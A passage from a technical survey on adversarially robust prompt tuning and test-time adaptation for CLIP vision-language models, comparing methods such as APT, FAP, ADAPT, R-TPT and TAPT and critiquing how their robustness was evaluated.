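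| Text only (AdvTP) | 45.6 ± 1.4 | 51.3 ± 1.2 | 54.4 ± 1.1 | 54.5 ± 0.4 |
| Both encoders (AdvMaPLe) | 16.5 ± 16.4 | 6.4 ± 1.0 | 33.2 ± 19.9 | 57.9 ± 0.8 |
| Both encoders (AdvVLP) | 18.3 ± 15.9 | 23.0 ± 13.3 | 51.8 ± 1.2 | 57.5 ± 0.7 |
| Both encoders, two-term loss (FAP) | 18.4 ± 16.6 | 31.3 ± 17.6 | 52.1 ± 0.7 | 55.2 ± 1.1 |

The text-only prompt trained reliably even though it also used only attacked images. Training failures therefore can't explain why APT, another text-only prompt, learns the base classes well but loses accuracy on new ones. FAP's loss function doesn't remove the risk of such failures, since FAP's results with two and four shots still vary enormously between runs.

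The two-term loss made training unstable in a different way in designs that compute the image-side vectors from the text-side ones. The term that keeps clean and attacked predictions close sometimes dropped to zero early in training while the loss on clean images stayed high. A prompt that gives the same probabilities for every image would produce this pattern, because its clean and attacked predictions would be identical but wouldn't help classify the image. FAP avoids this problem by computing the text-side vectors from the image-side ones.

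Training changes that raise accuracy on base classes don't necessarily help as much on new ones. In one of the paper's tests, training AdvVLP with the FAP loss and changing nothing else raised clean accuracy by 11.1 points on base classes but only 2.0 on new ones, and robust accuracy by 6.7 and 0.9 points. Including clean images in training isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy on new classes either. In another test, adding a clean-image term to the attacked-image loss lowered clean accuracy on new classes from 43.7% to 36.5%, and base accuracy fell as well.

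Yang and colleagues also attribute overfitting to small training sets and to ignoring clean images. In their 16-shot test on StanfordCars, training on attacked images alone gave 44.4% clean and 36.7% robust accuracy, while their full method gave 76.1% and 35.7%. Training on attacked images alone therefore gave much lower clean accuracy, but this was measured on the training classes, not on unseen ones. The full method's figures match neither of the paper's main 16-shot results for this dataset (74.6% and 26.2% at 4/255, 77.0% and 51.4% at 1/255), so it is hard to tell which setting the ablation used.

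Another possible explanation is that one prompt can't fit all the different attacked images. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning* (cited earlier as *MoAPT*), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared several short prompts with one long prompt of the same total size. On five datasets, two prompts of 16 vectors beat one of 32 by an average of 3.9 points of robust accuracy, and four of 16 beat one of 64 by 4.3 points. These tests used the training classes, so they measure how well a prompt fits its own task.

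### How much of the loss is specific to attacks

If tuned prompts relied on shortcuts that resist attack only on the base classes, images of new classes should be unusually easy to attack. A rough check is to divide the published robust accuracy by the published clean accuracy. This gives the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack, as long as attacks rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one. The table gives this share for the average base-to-new results of Chen and colleagues, in per cent.

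| Encoder and budget | Base, hand-crafted | Base, APT | New, hand-crafted | New, APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 33 | 47 | 38 | 36 |
| TeCoA, ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 74 | 77 | 75 | 72 |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 72 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| FARE, ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 37 | 51 | 40 | 34 |

On base classes, APT raises the share that survives. On new classes, the share is slightly lower than with the hand-crafted prompt for the TeCoA encoders, and clearly lower only for FARE. So APT's added protection is mostly lost on new classes, but APT isn't much less robust there than the hand-crafted prompt.

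In the first row, APT's robust accuracy would have been 11.5% instead of 11.0% if its correctly classified images had survived attack as often as the hand-crafted prompt's. About 4.6 of the 5.2 points of robust loss therefore come from errors on clean images, and 0.6 from weaker resistance to attack. With FARE, errors on clean images account for about 63% of the robust loss.

This calculation may understate the damage to robustness. When a prompt classifies fewer images correctly, those images are probably the easier ones, which should also stay correctly classified under attack more often. A fairer comparison would use only the new-class images that both prompts classify correctly before the attack, then count how many each prompt still classifies correctly under attack. This requires saved predictions for individual images but no further training.

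Individual datasets can also differ from the average. The surviving share falls on six of the eleven datasets and rises on five. On EuroSAT, it falls from 72% to 45%, so shortcuts remain a plausible part of the explanation there.

Prompts tuned on clean images also lose accuracy on new classes, so attacks can't be the only cause. We still need an experiment that varies the attack and the number of classes separately. ImageNet has enough images to tune prompts on 50 classes with 160 images each and on 500 classes with 16 images each, once with attacks and once without. Each prompt would be tuned on 8,000 images, and all four could then be tested on the other 500 classes. If the number of class names matters most, both 50-class prompts should do much worse than both 500-class prompts. If shortcuts learned from attacks matter most, the larger differences should be between the prompts trained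 with and without attacks. Measuring how far the tuned text vectors move from the hand-crafted ones in each run would also show whether this drift accounts for the losses.

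## Training a fixed prompt that transfers better

The best-supported remedy is to keep the tuned text vectors close to the hand-crafted ones during training, as ADAPT does. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, ADAPT's transfer loss on new classes is 3.2 points of clean accuracy and 0.5 points of robust accuracy, compared with 12.0 and 5.2 for APT. FAP and CAPT, which also produce a fixed prompt, instead train the model to make similar predictions on clean and attacked images.

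### FAP: matching clean and attacked predictions

APT's loss uses attacked images only. FAP splits the job in two. For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $p$ be the model's prediction on the clean image and $\tilde p$ its prediction on the attacked one. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(p,y)+\lambda\,\big(1+\cos(f(x),f(x+\delta))\big)\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\tilde p)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the clean image. The second term penalises any change in the prediction under attack, since the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two predictions agree. The factor in front of it lies between 0 and 2 and shrinks as the angle between the clean and attacked image vectors grows. To match this loss, the training attack chooses the image change that maximises the divergence, without using the label.

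*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* argues that training needs the factor that rewards different image vectors for clean and attacked images, even though both images should get the same answer. Without this factor, the paper argues, the model's learned vectors make the training attacks so weak that the attacked image barely differs from the clean one, and the model learns little from them. The evidence is a plot of image vectors from one Caltech101 class.

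The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. These are base-to-new results on ordinary CLIP at 1/255, with one column for each value of $\lambda$:

| Accuracy (%) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, clean | 52.47 | 51.79 | 46.99 | 48.49 | 46.15 | 41.57 |
| New classes, robust | 22.34 | 23.65 | 23.73 | 23.90 | 22.84 | 20.64 |
| Base classes, clean | 71.95 | 70.60 | 68.46 | 68.44 | 67.15 | 66.49 |
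| Base classes, robust | 36.31 | 39.15 | 40.36 | 41.38 | 40.58 | 39.04 |

Increasing $\lambda$ from 1.0 to 2.5 raises robust accuracy by 5.1 points on the base classes but only 1.6 on the new classes, and it lowers clean accuracy on the new classes by 4.0 points. Beyond 2.5, everything gets worse. Someone who chose $\lambda$ by robust accuracy on the base classes would pick 2.5, which is a poor choice for new classes, where 1.0 or 1.5 looks better. The sweep includes no value below 1.0.

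The same paper also tried other loss terms. The results below are clean/robust accuracy in per cent. The first two losses measure classification error on the attacked images, as APT's does, and the rest compare predictions on clean and attacked images. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each prediction with the average of the two.

| Loss | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
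| Attacked images only | 57.96/30.10 | 43.73/19.01 |
| Clean images + attacked images | 48.18/26.57 | 36.52/16.41 |
| Clean images + JS | 74.02/34.38 | 56.91/20.75 |
| Clean images + KL | 71.20/37.70 | 49.52/21.18 |
| Clean images + KL, vectors separated by squared error | 77.73/20.34 | 64.73/15.90 |
| Clean images + KL, vectors separated by absolute error | 74.02/30.56 | 57.41/17.59 |
| Clean images + KL, vectors separated by cosine (FAP) | 70.60/39.15 | 51.79/23.65 |

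FAP has the highest robust accuracy, and four of the other losses come close to or beat its clean accuracy on new classes. JS deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because it gains 7.4 points of clean accuracy on new classes over plain KL and loses only 0.4 points of robust accuracy. JS can't exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so a few images with completely different predictions can't dominate a batch's loss. For small differences, JS is also about a quarter the size of KL, so switching to it acts partly like lowering $\lambda$.

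The cosine factor has a similar side effect. If the clean and attacked vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the factor multiplies the KL term by 1.9. The rows with and without the factor therefore differ in the weight on consistency as well as in the separation of the vectors. A fair test would tune $\lambda$ separately for each row.

### CAPT: using the frozen model as a second reference

A model can satisfy FAP's consistency term while its clean predictions drift away from CLIP's. Yang and colleagues add a link to the frozen CLIP to prevent this. If $p^0$ is the frozen model's prediction on the clean image, CAPT's loss is

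$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(p,y)+\lambda\big[(1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p,p)+a\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p,p^0)\big]$$

with $\lambda=100$. The weight $a$ changes from image to image:

$$a=\frac{e^{L_{\text{CE}}(p^0,y)}}{e^{L_{\text{CE}}(p^0,y)}+e^{L_{\text{CE}}(p,y)}}$$

The stated aim is to favor the more reliable model, but this formula does the opposite. Suppose the frozen model has a loss of 0.2 on an image and the tuned model has a loss of 1.2. Then $a=1/(1+e)$, about 0.27, so the better model gets the smaller weight. The pseudo-code contains the same formula. Anyone re-implementing CAPT should try both signs.

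CAPT's large cross-dataset gains over the hand-crafted prompt are doubtful because its encoder weights may differ from the baseline's. Comparing CAPT with and without the frozen link avoids that problem if both versions use the same weights. For prompts tuned on ImageNet at 4/255, the link raises average clean accuracy on the ten other datasets from 48.0% to 48.7% and robust accuracy from 17.5% to 19.7%. On three sets of changed ImageNet pictures, clean accuracy stays the same and robust accuracy rises by 1.5 points.

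The link to the frozen model seems to help a little on unseen tasks, mostly with robustness. On EuroSAT, though, robust accuracy falls from 3.2% to 2.0%. Yang and colleagues don't run a base-to-new test, where the link ought to matter most.

### ADAPT: pulling the text vectors back

Chen and colleagues act on the text vectors directly. ADAPT trains the prompt that the user will keep, called the target prompt, alongside a small pool of decoy prompts meant to absorb shortcuts. Each update has three steps:

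1. Attack a batch of images through the target prompt.
2. Pick one decoy at random and train it to classify these attacked images while moving its text vectors away from the hand-crafted ones.
3. Train the target prompt on the same attacked images, keeping it near the hand-crafted text and at right angles to the decoy.

Write $t_c$, $d_c$ and $h_c$ for the text vectors of class $c$ under the target, decoy and hand-crafted prompts, and $\bar t$ and $\bar d$ for the averages over all training classes. The decoy's loss is

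$$L_{\text{decoy}}=L_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta,y;d)+0.01\,\cos(d,h)$$

and the target's loss is

$$L_{\text{target}}=L_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta,y;t)+30\,\lVert t-h\rVert_1+0.05\,\cos^2(\bar t,\bar d)$$

The middle term of the target's loss pulls the target towards the hand-crafted prompt. The last term is smallest when the average target vector is perpendicular to the average decoy vector, and it updates only the target. The user discards the decoys after training, so classifying an image takes no longer than with APT.

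The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ normally means a sum of absolute differences, here over 512 numbers per class. For two text vectors 0.5 apart, that sum would be around 9, and multiplying it by the weight of 30 would swamp the classification loss. Averaging over the 512 numbers instead gives a weighted penalty of about 0.5. The code probably averages, since ADAPT changes accuracy on the base classes a great deal.

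### How much of the loss ADAPT removes

The table shows the transfer loss on new classes, in points of clean/robust accuracy. A negative number means the tuned prompt beats the hand-crafted one. ADAPT-M is the version with learned vectors in both encoders, and the last two rows leave out ImageNet.

| Encoder and budget | APT | ADAPT | FAP | ADAPT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 12.0/5.2 | 3.2/0.5 | 2.4/0.0 | 0.8/−1.6 |
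| TeCoA, ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 11.6/10.0 | 4.5/3.6 | −1.1/−1.7 | −5.6/−4.3 |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 9.4/7.6 | 3.8/2.0 | 3.3/1.3 | −0.1/−0.8 |
| FARE, ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 11.6/7.5 | 3.5/0.6 | 6.5/−1.4 | 1.4/−4.8 |

ADAPT transfers better without losing accuracy on the base classes. With the first row's encoder and budget, it scores 60.04% clean and 27.48% robust accuracy on those classes, slightly above APT on both.

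ADAPT's average depends heavily on EuroSAT, where clean accuracy on new classes rises from 12.0% with APT to 42.6% with ADAPT, well above the hand-crafted prompt's 30.9%. Without EuroSAT, ADAPT's average loss in clean accuracy at 4/255 is 4.7 points rather than 3.2. On flowers and UCF101, where APT lost about 19 points each, ADAPT still loses more than 14 on each.

ADAPT-M depends on cars in the same way, gaining 19 points there. Without cars, it loses 2.7 points of clean accuracy at 4/255. Its result at 1/255 is much more convincing, with 61.21% clean accuracy and 45.89% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy there is higher than the hand-crafted prompt's on six of the eleven datasets and at most about 2 points lower on the others.

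That advantage disappears when the dataset changes. When prompts are tuned on ImageNet and tested on the ten other datasets at 4/255, ADAPT-M loses 2.0 points of clean accuracy, the most of any prompt in the comparison. APT loses 1.6 points and ADAPT loses 0.6. ADAPT and ADAPT-M both gain about a point of robust accuracy. As with FAP, image-side vectors seem to help most when the new classes appear in the same kind of picture as the classes used for tuning.

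All these figures may slightly overstate ADAPT's performance. Chen and colleagues tested different numbers of decoys and different loss weights on the same eleven base-to-new tests, and the settings they use are the ones with the best average. They don't mention using separate validation classes to choose these settings.

### Which part of ADAPT does the work

Chen and colleagues removed one part of ADAPT at a time, again at 4/255:

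| Prompt | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 60.04/27.48 | 38.98/15.65 |
| Without the pull towards the hand-crafted prompt | 58.34/27.37 | 34.14/12.54 |
| Without the orthogonality term | 60.19/27.56 | 37.52/13.16 |
| Without the decoy pool | 59.95/27.55 | 36.43/14.75 |
| Without pushing decoys from the hand-crafted text | 59.80/27.49 | 38.25/14.99 |
| APT | 58.62/27.40 | 30.13/10.96 |

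Removing the pull lowers accuracy the most. The row without the orthogonality term is in effect APT plus the pull, because the decoys influence the target prompt only through that term. The pull alone therefore accounts for 7.4 of the 8.9 points of clean accuracy that ADAPT gains over APT, and 2.2 of the 4.7 points of robust accuracy. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that a similar penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy on clean images.

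The evidence for the decoys is weaker. Removing the decoy pool also removes the orthogonality term, so the row without the pool and the row without the term should describe the same training of the target prompt. Yet they differ by 1.1 points in clean accuracy and 1.6 points in robust accuracy. Either training runs vary by that much, or the row without the pool still keeps a single decoy. If the difference is run-to-run variation, that variation is as large as some of the effects in the table.

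There is also a puzzle about how the orthogonality term could work. It uses only the average text vector. For unit vectors, the score of class $c$ splits into

$$z^\top t_c=z^\top\bar t+z^\top(t_c-\bar t)$$

and the first part is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The term thus acts on the one part of the text vectors that can't distinguish between classes. It can still have an indirect effect, since all classes share the same context vectors and moving the average moves the rest too. But it doesn't directly limit the shortcut part of each class's vector, which is the quantity in the theorem behind ADAPT. A version that compared target and decoy vectors class by class would fit the theory better.

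APT with the pull and no decoys is a sensible first choice. It is easy to add to existing code, and the hand-crafted vectors need computing only once. The pull needs a large weight. Chen and colleagues found that small weights did much worse, while results were stable between 30 and 40.

### What ADAPT costs, and an attack that uses its decoys

Training on half of ImageNet's classes on a Quadro RTX 8000 graphics card took:

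| Method | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| APT | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| ADAPT | 9.7 | 27.5 |
| FAP | 11.2 | 19.8 |
| ADAPT-M | 13.8 | 27.5 |

Most of the extra memory holds the calculations for the active decoy's text vectors, one for each class, so the increase is smaller on datasets with fewer classes. On DTD, ADAPT needed 2.8 GB and 17 minutes, compared with APT's 2.4 GB and 13 minutes.

The decoy attack chooses three target classes by combining two scores, one for how closely a wrong class competes with the right one under the target prompt and one for how well the wrong class matches the decoys. It pushes the image towards each target in turn and keeps the most damaging result. On the base classes, it cut ADAPT's robust accuracy from 27.48% to 23.62%, about the same relative fall as on the new classes. The paper gives no result for the hand-crafted prompt under a comparable three-target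 attack, so ADAPT's 13.66% on new classes shouldn't be compared with that prompt's 16.14% under plain PGD.

### More varied attacks, and more than one prompt

Another 2025 method, ER-APT, by Jia and colleagues, keeps FAP's design with learned vectors in both encoders but makes the training attacks more varied. It starts with nine attacked copies of each image. In each of two rounds, it moves every copy a step along the gradient and keeps the three with the highest loss. It then makes three more by adding a little random noise and another three by blending random pairs. Training uses the three copies with the highest loss from the last round.

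ER-APT also adjusts the weights of the clean and consistency losses after each epoch, lowering the weight of whichever loss is falling faster. The adjustment is small. If the clean loss drops to 80% of its previous value while the consistency loss doesn't change, the weights go from 1.0 and 1.5 to about 0.90 and 1.65.

On ordinary CLIP with a perturbation size of 1/255, ER-APT reaches 53.88% clean and 26.29% robust accuracy on new classes, compared with 49.58% and 21.86% for FAP, but takes 1.4 to 1.7 times as long to train. FAP has two published results for these settings, and ER-APT's lead over the better one is smaller, at 2.1 points for clean accuracy and 2.6 for robust accuracy. The comparison doesn't include a hand-crafted prompt, so the transfer loss is unknown.

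The paper's AutoAttack scores don't show whether the gain is real. FAP's accuracy on ImageNet is 41.9% under AutoAttack but only 22.9% under PGD, even though PGD is the weaker attack. There is probably an error in the attack or the table.

Zhao and colleagues train several prompts and mix their text vectors, with weights that depend on the image. With equal weights, the mixture is a fixed classifier with one averaged text vector per class. On Caltech101 with 16 shots, averaging raised robust accuracy from 56.75% to 59.19%, and image-dependent weights raised it to 60.12%, so most of the gain doesn't require adapting to the image. But these results are for classes seen in training. On other datasets, they tested only the image-dependent version, and its clean accuracy was still 9 points below the hand-crafted prompt's.

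### Practical choices

Researchers have tested only one of the simple measures, the pull towards the hand-crafted text, on its own with attacked training images and on unseen classes. The others are plausible but have not been tested this way.

**Fewer context vectors.** The comparisons described earlier favour short prompts, but only one varied length alone, and it used clean images. A short prompt loses some accuracy on the training classes, so it makes sense to start with one to four vectors and lengthen the prompt only if accuracy on held-out classes doesn't fall.

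**Stopping earlier.** The rising loss on new classes in the Caltech101 run suggests that a shorter run would help, but Chen and colleagues didn't report whether stopping at the best point eliminates the transfer loss. A researcher can test this by holding out about a fifth of the training classes, using them to choose the number of epochs, and then retraining on all the training classes for that long. The same held-out classes can also be used to choose $\lambda$ in FAP or the strength of the pull in ADAPT.

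Tuning on more classes may help a prompt transfer. APT loses far less accuracy on unseen tasks when tuned on all of ImageNet than on a small dataset, though ImageNet also has more images. Extra images of the same classes seem to matter less. When FAP went from 16 to 32 images per ImageNet class and from nine to twelve layers with prompts, its average accuracy across datasets rose by 1.8 points on clean images and 0.3 on attacked ones.

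The names of other classes may be enough when no images of them are available. The pull compares only text vectors, so it can cover any class name, including ones the user expects to need later. Jung and Lee's method for clean images uses 200 extra names per dataset in a similar way. ADAPT applies the pull only to the training classes, but extending it to other names would be an easy experiment.

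**Going back to the hand-crafted prompt** is easy when the user knows which images belong to unseen classes. If all the classes are in a single list, the user could combine tuned text vectors for the trained classes with hand-crafted ones for the rest, but the two sets of scores may not be comparable. Suppose an image of an unseen flower has a similarity of 0.25 to the hand-crafted text for its own class and 0.27 to the tuned text for a trained flower. The model then picks the trained flower, with a probability of 88% if these are the only two options. Before relying on a mixed list, the user should test it on images from both trained and unseen classes, with an attack that can target any class on the list.

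A compromise is to blend the two text vectors of each class:

$$w_c=(1-a)\,h_c+a\,t_c$$

Setting $a=0$ gives the hand-crafted prompt and $a=1$ gives the tuned one. Values in between proportionally reduce the distance from the hand-crafted text without further training. The best value can again be chosen using held-out classes. Because blending changes the classifier, the attack must be rerun for each value of $a$.

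## Adapting the prompt to each input instead

A defence can adjust the prompt or the image for each input, without labels, instead of using one frozen prompt. On clean images, the main methods stay close to the hand-crafted prompt's average accuracy. Their published robust accuracies are high, but most come from attacks on the unadapted model. Robust accuracy falls steeply when the attacker takes the adaptation into account.

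### R-TPT

The method that Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, propose needs no training set. It starts from "a photo of a" and treats each test image as follows:

1. Make a batch of 64 views, which are the image and randomly altered copies of it, such as crops.
2. Classify each view and keep those with the lowest entropy. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes look equally likely.
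3. Change the four context vectors by one optimiser step that lowers the average entropy of the kept views.
4. Classify all the views with the new prompt and average the predictions, giving more weight to the views that look reliable.
5. Discard the new prompt and start the next image from "a photo of a".

An earlier method for clean images, TPT, lowers the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ instead. Sheng and colleagues split that quantity in two:

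$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\Big(H(p_b)+\mathrm{KL}(p_b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big)$$

where $B$ is the set of kept views. The second term pulls every view towards the average, which is harmful if the attacked original dominates it. R-TPT drops that term.

Suppose the attacked original gives "cat" 99%, while a crop gives "dog" 80%. The average favours "cat" at about 60%, so TPT pushes both views towards "cat". With R-TPT's loss, each view pulls the prompt towards the class it favours. The crop's pull is about five times as strong, because a prediction that is already 99% certain has little entropy left to reduce.

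A view's reliability is its average cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours among the views. A softmax turns these values into weights:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k\in N_i}\cos(f_i,f_k)$$

A plain softmax would give the views similar weights, since reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 produce weights that differ by a factor of only 1.5. The paper's plots show a weight near zero for the attacked original, so the code probably divides the reliabilities by a small temperature that is missing from the formula.

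Tuning the prompt contributes little of the robustness. These are averages over eight datasets, for a CLIP model with a ResNet50 image encoder at 1/255:

| Parts in use | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (hand-crafted prompt) | 53.2 | 2.4 |
| Prompt tuning only | 55.2 | 3.6 |
| Plain average of the views | 50.6 | 41.3 |
| Plain average and prompt tuning | 53.3 | 44.3 |
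| Weighted average | 51.6 | 44.3 |
| Weighted average and prompt tuning (R-TPT) | 53.7 | 45.8 |

Averaging the views supplies 39 of the 43 points. Prompt tuning mostly restores the clean accuracy that averaging reduces. The robust averages are also slightly too high, because the attack evidently didn't run on the aircraft dataset, where every method has exactly the same accuracy with and without it.

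R-TPT has no training classes to overfit, so its clean transfer loss is small. With ViT-B/16, it averages 61.1%, compared with 61.4% for the hand-crafted prompt. On EuroSAT, however, accuracy falls from 42.2% to 34.7%. Plain averaging does even worse there, at 28.2%, so the altered views seem to work poorly on satellite images.

### TAPT

TAPT, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, combines a fixed prompt with adaptation. (This is a different Wang from the one behind PMG-AFT.) It starts from vectors tuned adversarially on ImageNet, which sit in the image encoder or in both encoders. For each test image it makes 64 views by cropping and flipping, keeps the most confident tenth, and takes one step to lower

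$$L=H(\bar p)+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}}$$

The entropy term is the same as TPT's, including the part that R-TPT removes. For the other two terms, TAPT computes the mean and variance of the views' vectors at each layer of the image encoder and measures their distance from stored ImageNet values. The stored values in $L_{\text{adv}}$ come from an adversarially tuned prompt, and those in $L_{\text{clean}}$ come from a prompt tuned on clean images.

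The paper sets $\alpha=0.5$ and measures distance by absolute differences. For a number $m$ and stored values $a$ and $b$, the penalty $0.5|m-a|+0.5|m-b|$ is the same anywhere between $a$ and $b$ and rises only outside that range. The loss therefore doesn't steer the views towards a compromise between the two sets of values.

TAPT resets the prompt after every image. Wang and colleagues also tried resetting less often:

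| Images between resets | ImageNet, robust (%) | Ten other datasets, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.92 | 47.85 |
| 4 | 50.69 | 47.91 |
| 32 | 51.62 | 44.50 |
| Never reset | 0.48 | 3.79 |

The paper says that adapting the prompt continuously can further improve robust accuracy, but only in short runs. Without resets, the model may end up giving the same confident answer to every image, since this also minimises entropy. Carrying the prompt over would also let an attacker corrupt it with earlier images, so the paper recommends resetting it for every image.

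### The case against fixed prompts

Wang and colleagues make three objections to fixed adversarial prompts. The prompts depend on the data they were tuned on, they need labelled images for each task, and they "often compromise the model's overall generalization performance". For the last point, they cite two studies, from 2018 and 2021, which concern image classifiers in general, not prompts. Sheng and colleagues object mainly that fixed prompts need labelled data and lack flexibility between tasks.

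Tuning a fixed prompt does require labels, but the TAPT paper's evidence that such prompts generalise poorly is mixed. The fixed prompts in the paper, tuned on ImageNet with ordinary CLIP weights, have higher robust accuracy than the hand-crafted prompt on all ten unseen datasets. Under PGD attacks on ViT-B/16 with a budget of 1/255, average robust accuracy across those datasets and ImageNet rises from 4.5% with the hand-crafted prompt to between 20.8% and 22.7% with the tuned prompts.

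For clean accuracy, the paper compares TAPT only with the fixed prompts. Sheng and colleagues report hand-crafted results for the same model, which fill the gap. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent for the design with separate vectors in the two encoders:

| Dataset | Hand-crafted | Fixed prompt | TAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.2 | 17.2 | 48.3 |
| UCF101 | 65.2 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| OxfordPets | 88.3 | 80.7 | 82.5 |

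The fixed prompt loses accuracy on these three datasets, and TAPT recovers much of it on two of them. But both methods change the image side as well as the text, so the figures don't show that the learned text causes the loss.

### Newer methods

**Counterattacks** leave the prompt alone and change the image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, which introduced the idea (*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, 2025), builds on the "false stability" of attacked images: their vectors move unusually little when someone adds a bit of noise. The method, TTC, looks for such images and then searches for a small pixel change $\delta$ that moves the vector as far as possible from where it is:

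$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_c}\;\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2$$

If the attack has pushed the image to a wrong place, moving away from that place may help.

TTC performs poorly against strong attacks. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) reports that TTC's robust accuracy on Caltech101 fell from 78.8% against one PGD step at 1/255 to 26.3% against 100 steps at 4/255. The paper's method, MAC, uses two views instead of one. It estimates how corrupted each view is from how far its vector moves under a further random alteration, and scales the counterattack accordingly. With ViT-B/32 at 4/255, MAC averages 58.7% clean and 45.2% robust accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 59.3% and 37.5% for R-TPT.

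*Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents **RITA**, which compares 64 views of a test image with four prompts per class. It uses optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another with the smallest total distance. The distance between a pair is one minus its cosine similarity. RITA assigns the image to the class with the smallest total distance. It also stores confidently classified views of earlier test images and compares new images with them.

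RITA improves only slightly on plain averaging of the views' predictions. At 1/255, its robust accuracy is 49.7% with ViT-B/32 and 52.7% with ViT-B/16, against 48.3% and 51.6% for averaging. The gain may be small because a strong smoothing term in optimal transport spreads the matching evenly over all pairs, which makes the cost one minus the average similarity. Plain averaging also slightly beats R-TPT in these tests.

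Because RITA stores views from earlier images, its answers depend on the order of the images, and an attacker could corrupt the stored views. The paper describes its tests as handling each image independently, which is inconsistent with keeping a memory between images.

**Closed-loop bidirectional prompting** (CLBP) is only partly a test-time method, because the two small networks that adapt CLIP to each image are first trained on labelled, attacked images. One network turns the class texts into extra vectors for the image encoder. The other uses the resulting image vector to shift the context vectors of the text prompt. CLBP does this for 32 views of the image and combines them with weights much like R-TPT's.

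*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reports average clean accuracy of 59.99% and robust accuracy of 52.77% at 1/255 over ten datasets, after training on ImageNet. Excluding ImageNet, which is one of the ten, lowers the averages to 59.3% and 52.1%, and clean accuracy goes from 0.4 points above original CLIP to 0.3 points below it. On EuroSAT, clean accuracy falls by 15.7 points.

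In the paper's base-to-new test, CLBP reaches 62.51% clean and 54.92% robust accuracy on new classes, compared with 49.58% and 21.86% for FAP. The FAP figures are the same as those in FAP's own paper, so both methods start from ordinary CLIP and face the same attack budget. But CLBP combines 32 views, while FAP uses one. FAP also reached 43.3% robust accuracy on new classes at this budget when it used a robust encoder, as reported earlier. Against that result, CLBP's lead in robust accuracy would be under 12 points instead of 33.

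An ablation suggests how much the views matter. Switching off both networks and the fixed starting text lowered robust accuracy only from 92.0% to 84.5% on Caltech101, but from 57.6% to 35.6% on DTD, so the trained parts appear to add much more on DTD.

Other 2026 variants mainly change how the method treats the views. *SS-TPT* (2026) scores the quality of each view and uses the scores to guide both the tuning and the final answer. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) uses the model's attention to find undisturbed parts of the image. It reports 40.3% robust accuracy with ViT-B/32, 5 points above R-TPT.

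### Attacking the model before it adapts

Sheng and colleagues compute their attacks on CLIP before adaptation, arguing that a real attacker would have the open-source model but not the owner's defence. Zhu and colleagues' attack also targets the prediction for the original image, and Kim and Um's main attack targets frozen CLIP.

Such an attack fits its pixel changes to one image and one set of text vectors. A crop or small rotation moves those changes relative to the patches that the encoder reads, so they no longer have their intended combined effect. The attacker could have searched for changes that survive these alterations but did not. High robust accuracy may therefore show only that the attack was designed for a different model.

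MAC depends heavily on this effect. Without the slight rotation, shift and rescaling it applies to each view, its robust accuracy falls from 45.2% to 6.0%. With the larger ViT-L/14 model, MAC also classifies attacked aircraft images more accurately than clean ones (31.3% against 28.0%), possibly because the attacker used the true label to choose the pixel changes, so those changes contain information about that label.

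Another warning sign in TAPT's results is that its accuracy on Caltech101 does not fall when PGD is replaced by AutoAttack, a stronger attack. With shared vectors in both encoders and ViT-B/16, TAPT scores 81.0% under PGD and 81.5% under AutoAttack, while the fixed prompt it starts from drops from 61.7% to 53.2%.

The R-TPT paper unintentionally shows how much robust accuracy depends on which model the attack targets. A TeCoA model with 33.4% clean accuracy has 13.1% robust accuracy in one of the paper's tables and 32.2% in another, with the same perturbation limit of 4/255. The second table apparently reuses an attack computed on ordinary CLIP, which has almost no effect on TeCoA even though TeCoA doesn't adapt to each input.

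If the attacker really is ignorant of the defence, fixed defences should get the same benefit. The second table allows that comparison. These averages leave out the faulty aircraft results:

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, hand-crafted prompt | 37.3 | 35.9 |
| TeCoA, APT prompt | 45.2 | 43.7 |
| FARE, hand-crafted prompt | 46.9 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary CLIP, R-TPT | 62.5 | 39.1 |

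R-TPT is far better on clean images, but a hand-crafted prompt on the FARE encoder is almost 6 points more robust. The APT prompts were tuned on each dataset, so their row doesn't measure transfer.

### Attacking the whole procedure

An attacker who knows the defence can include it in the search:

1. Draw a random set of views of the current image.
2. Run the whole defence on them, including any prompt update and weighting.
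3. Trace the error on the final answer back to the pixels.
4. Repeat with $n$ fresh draws and average the gradients.
5. Take a PGD step along the average.

If $D(x;a_i)$ is the defence's output with random choices $a_i$, the average gradient is

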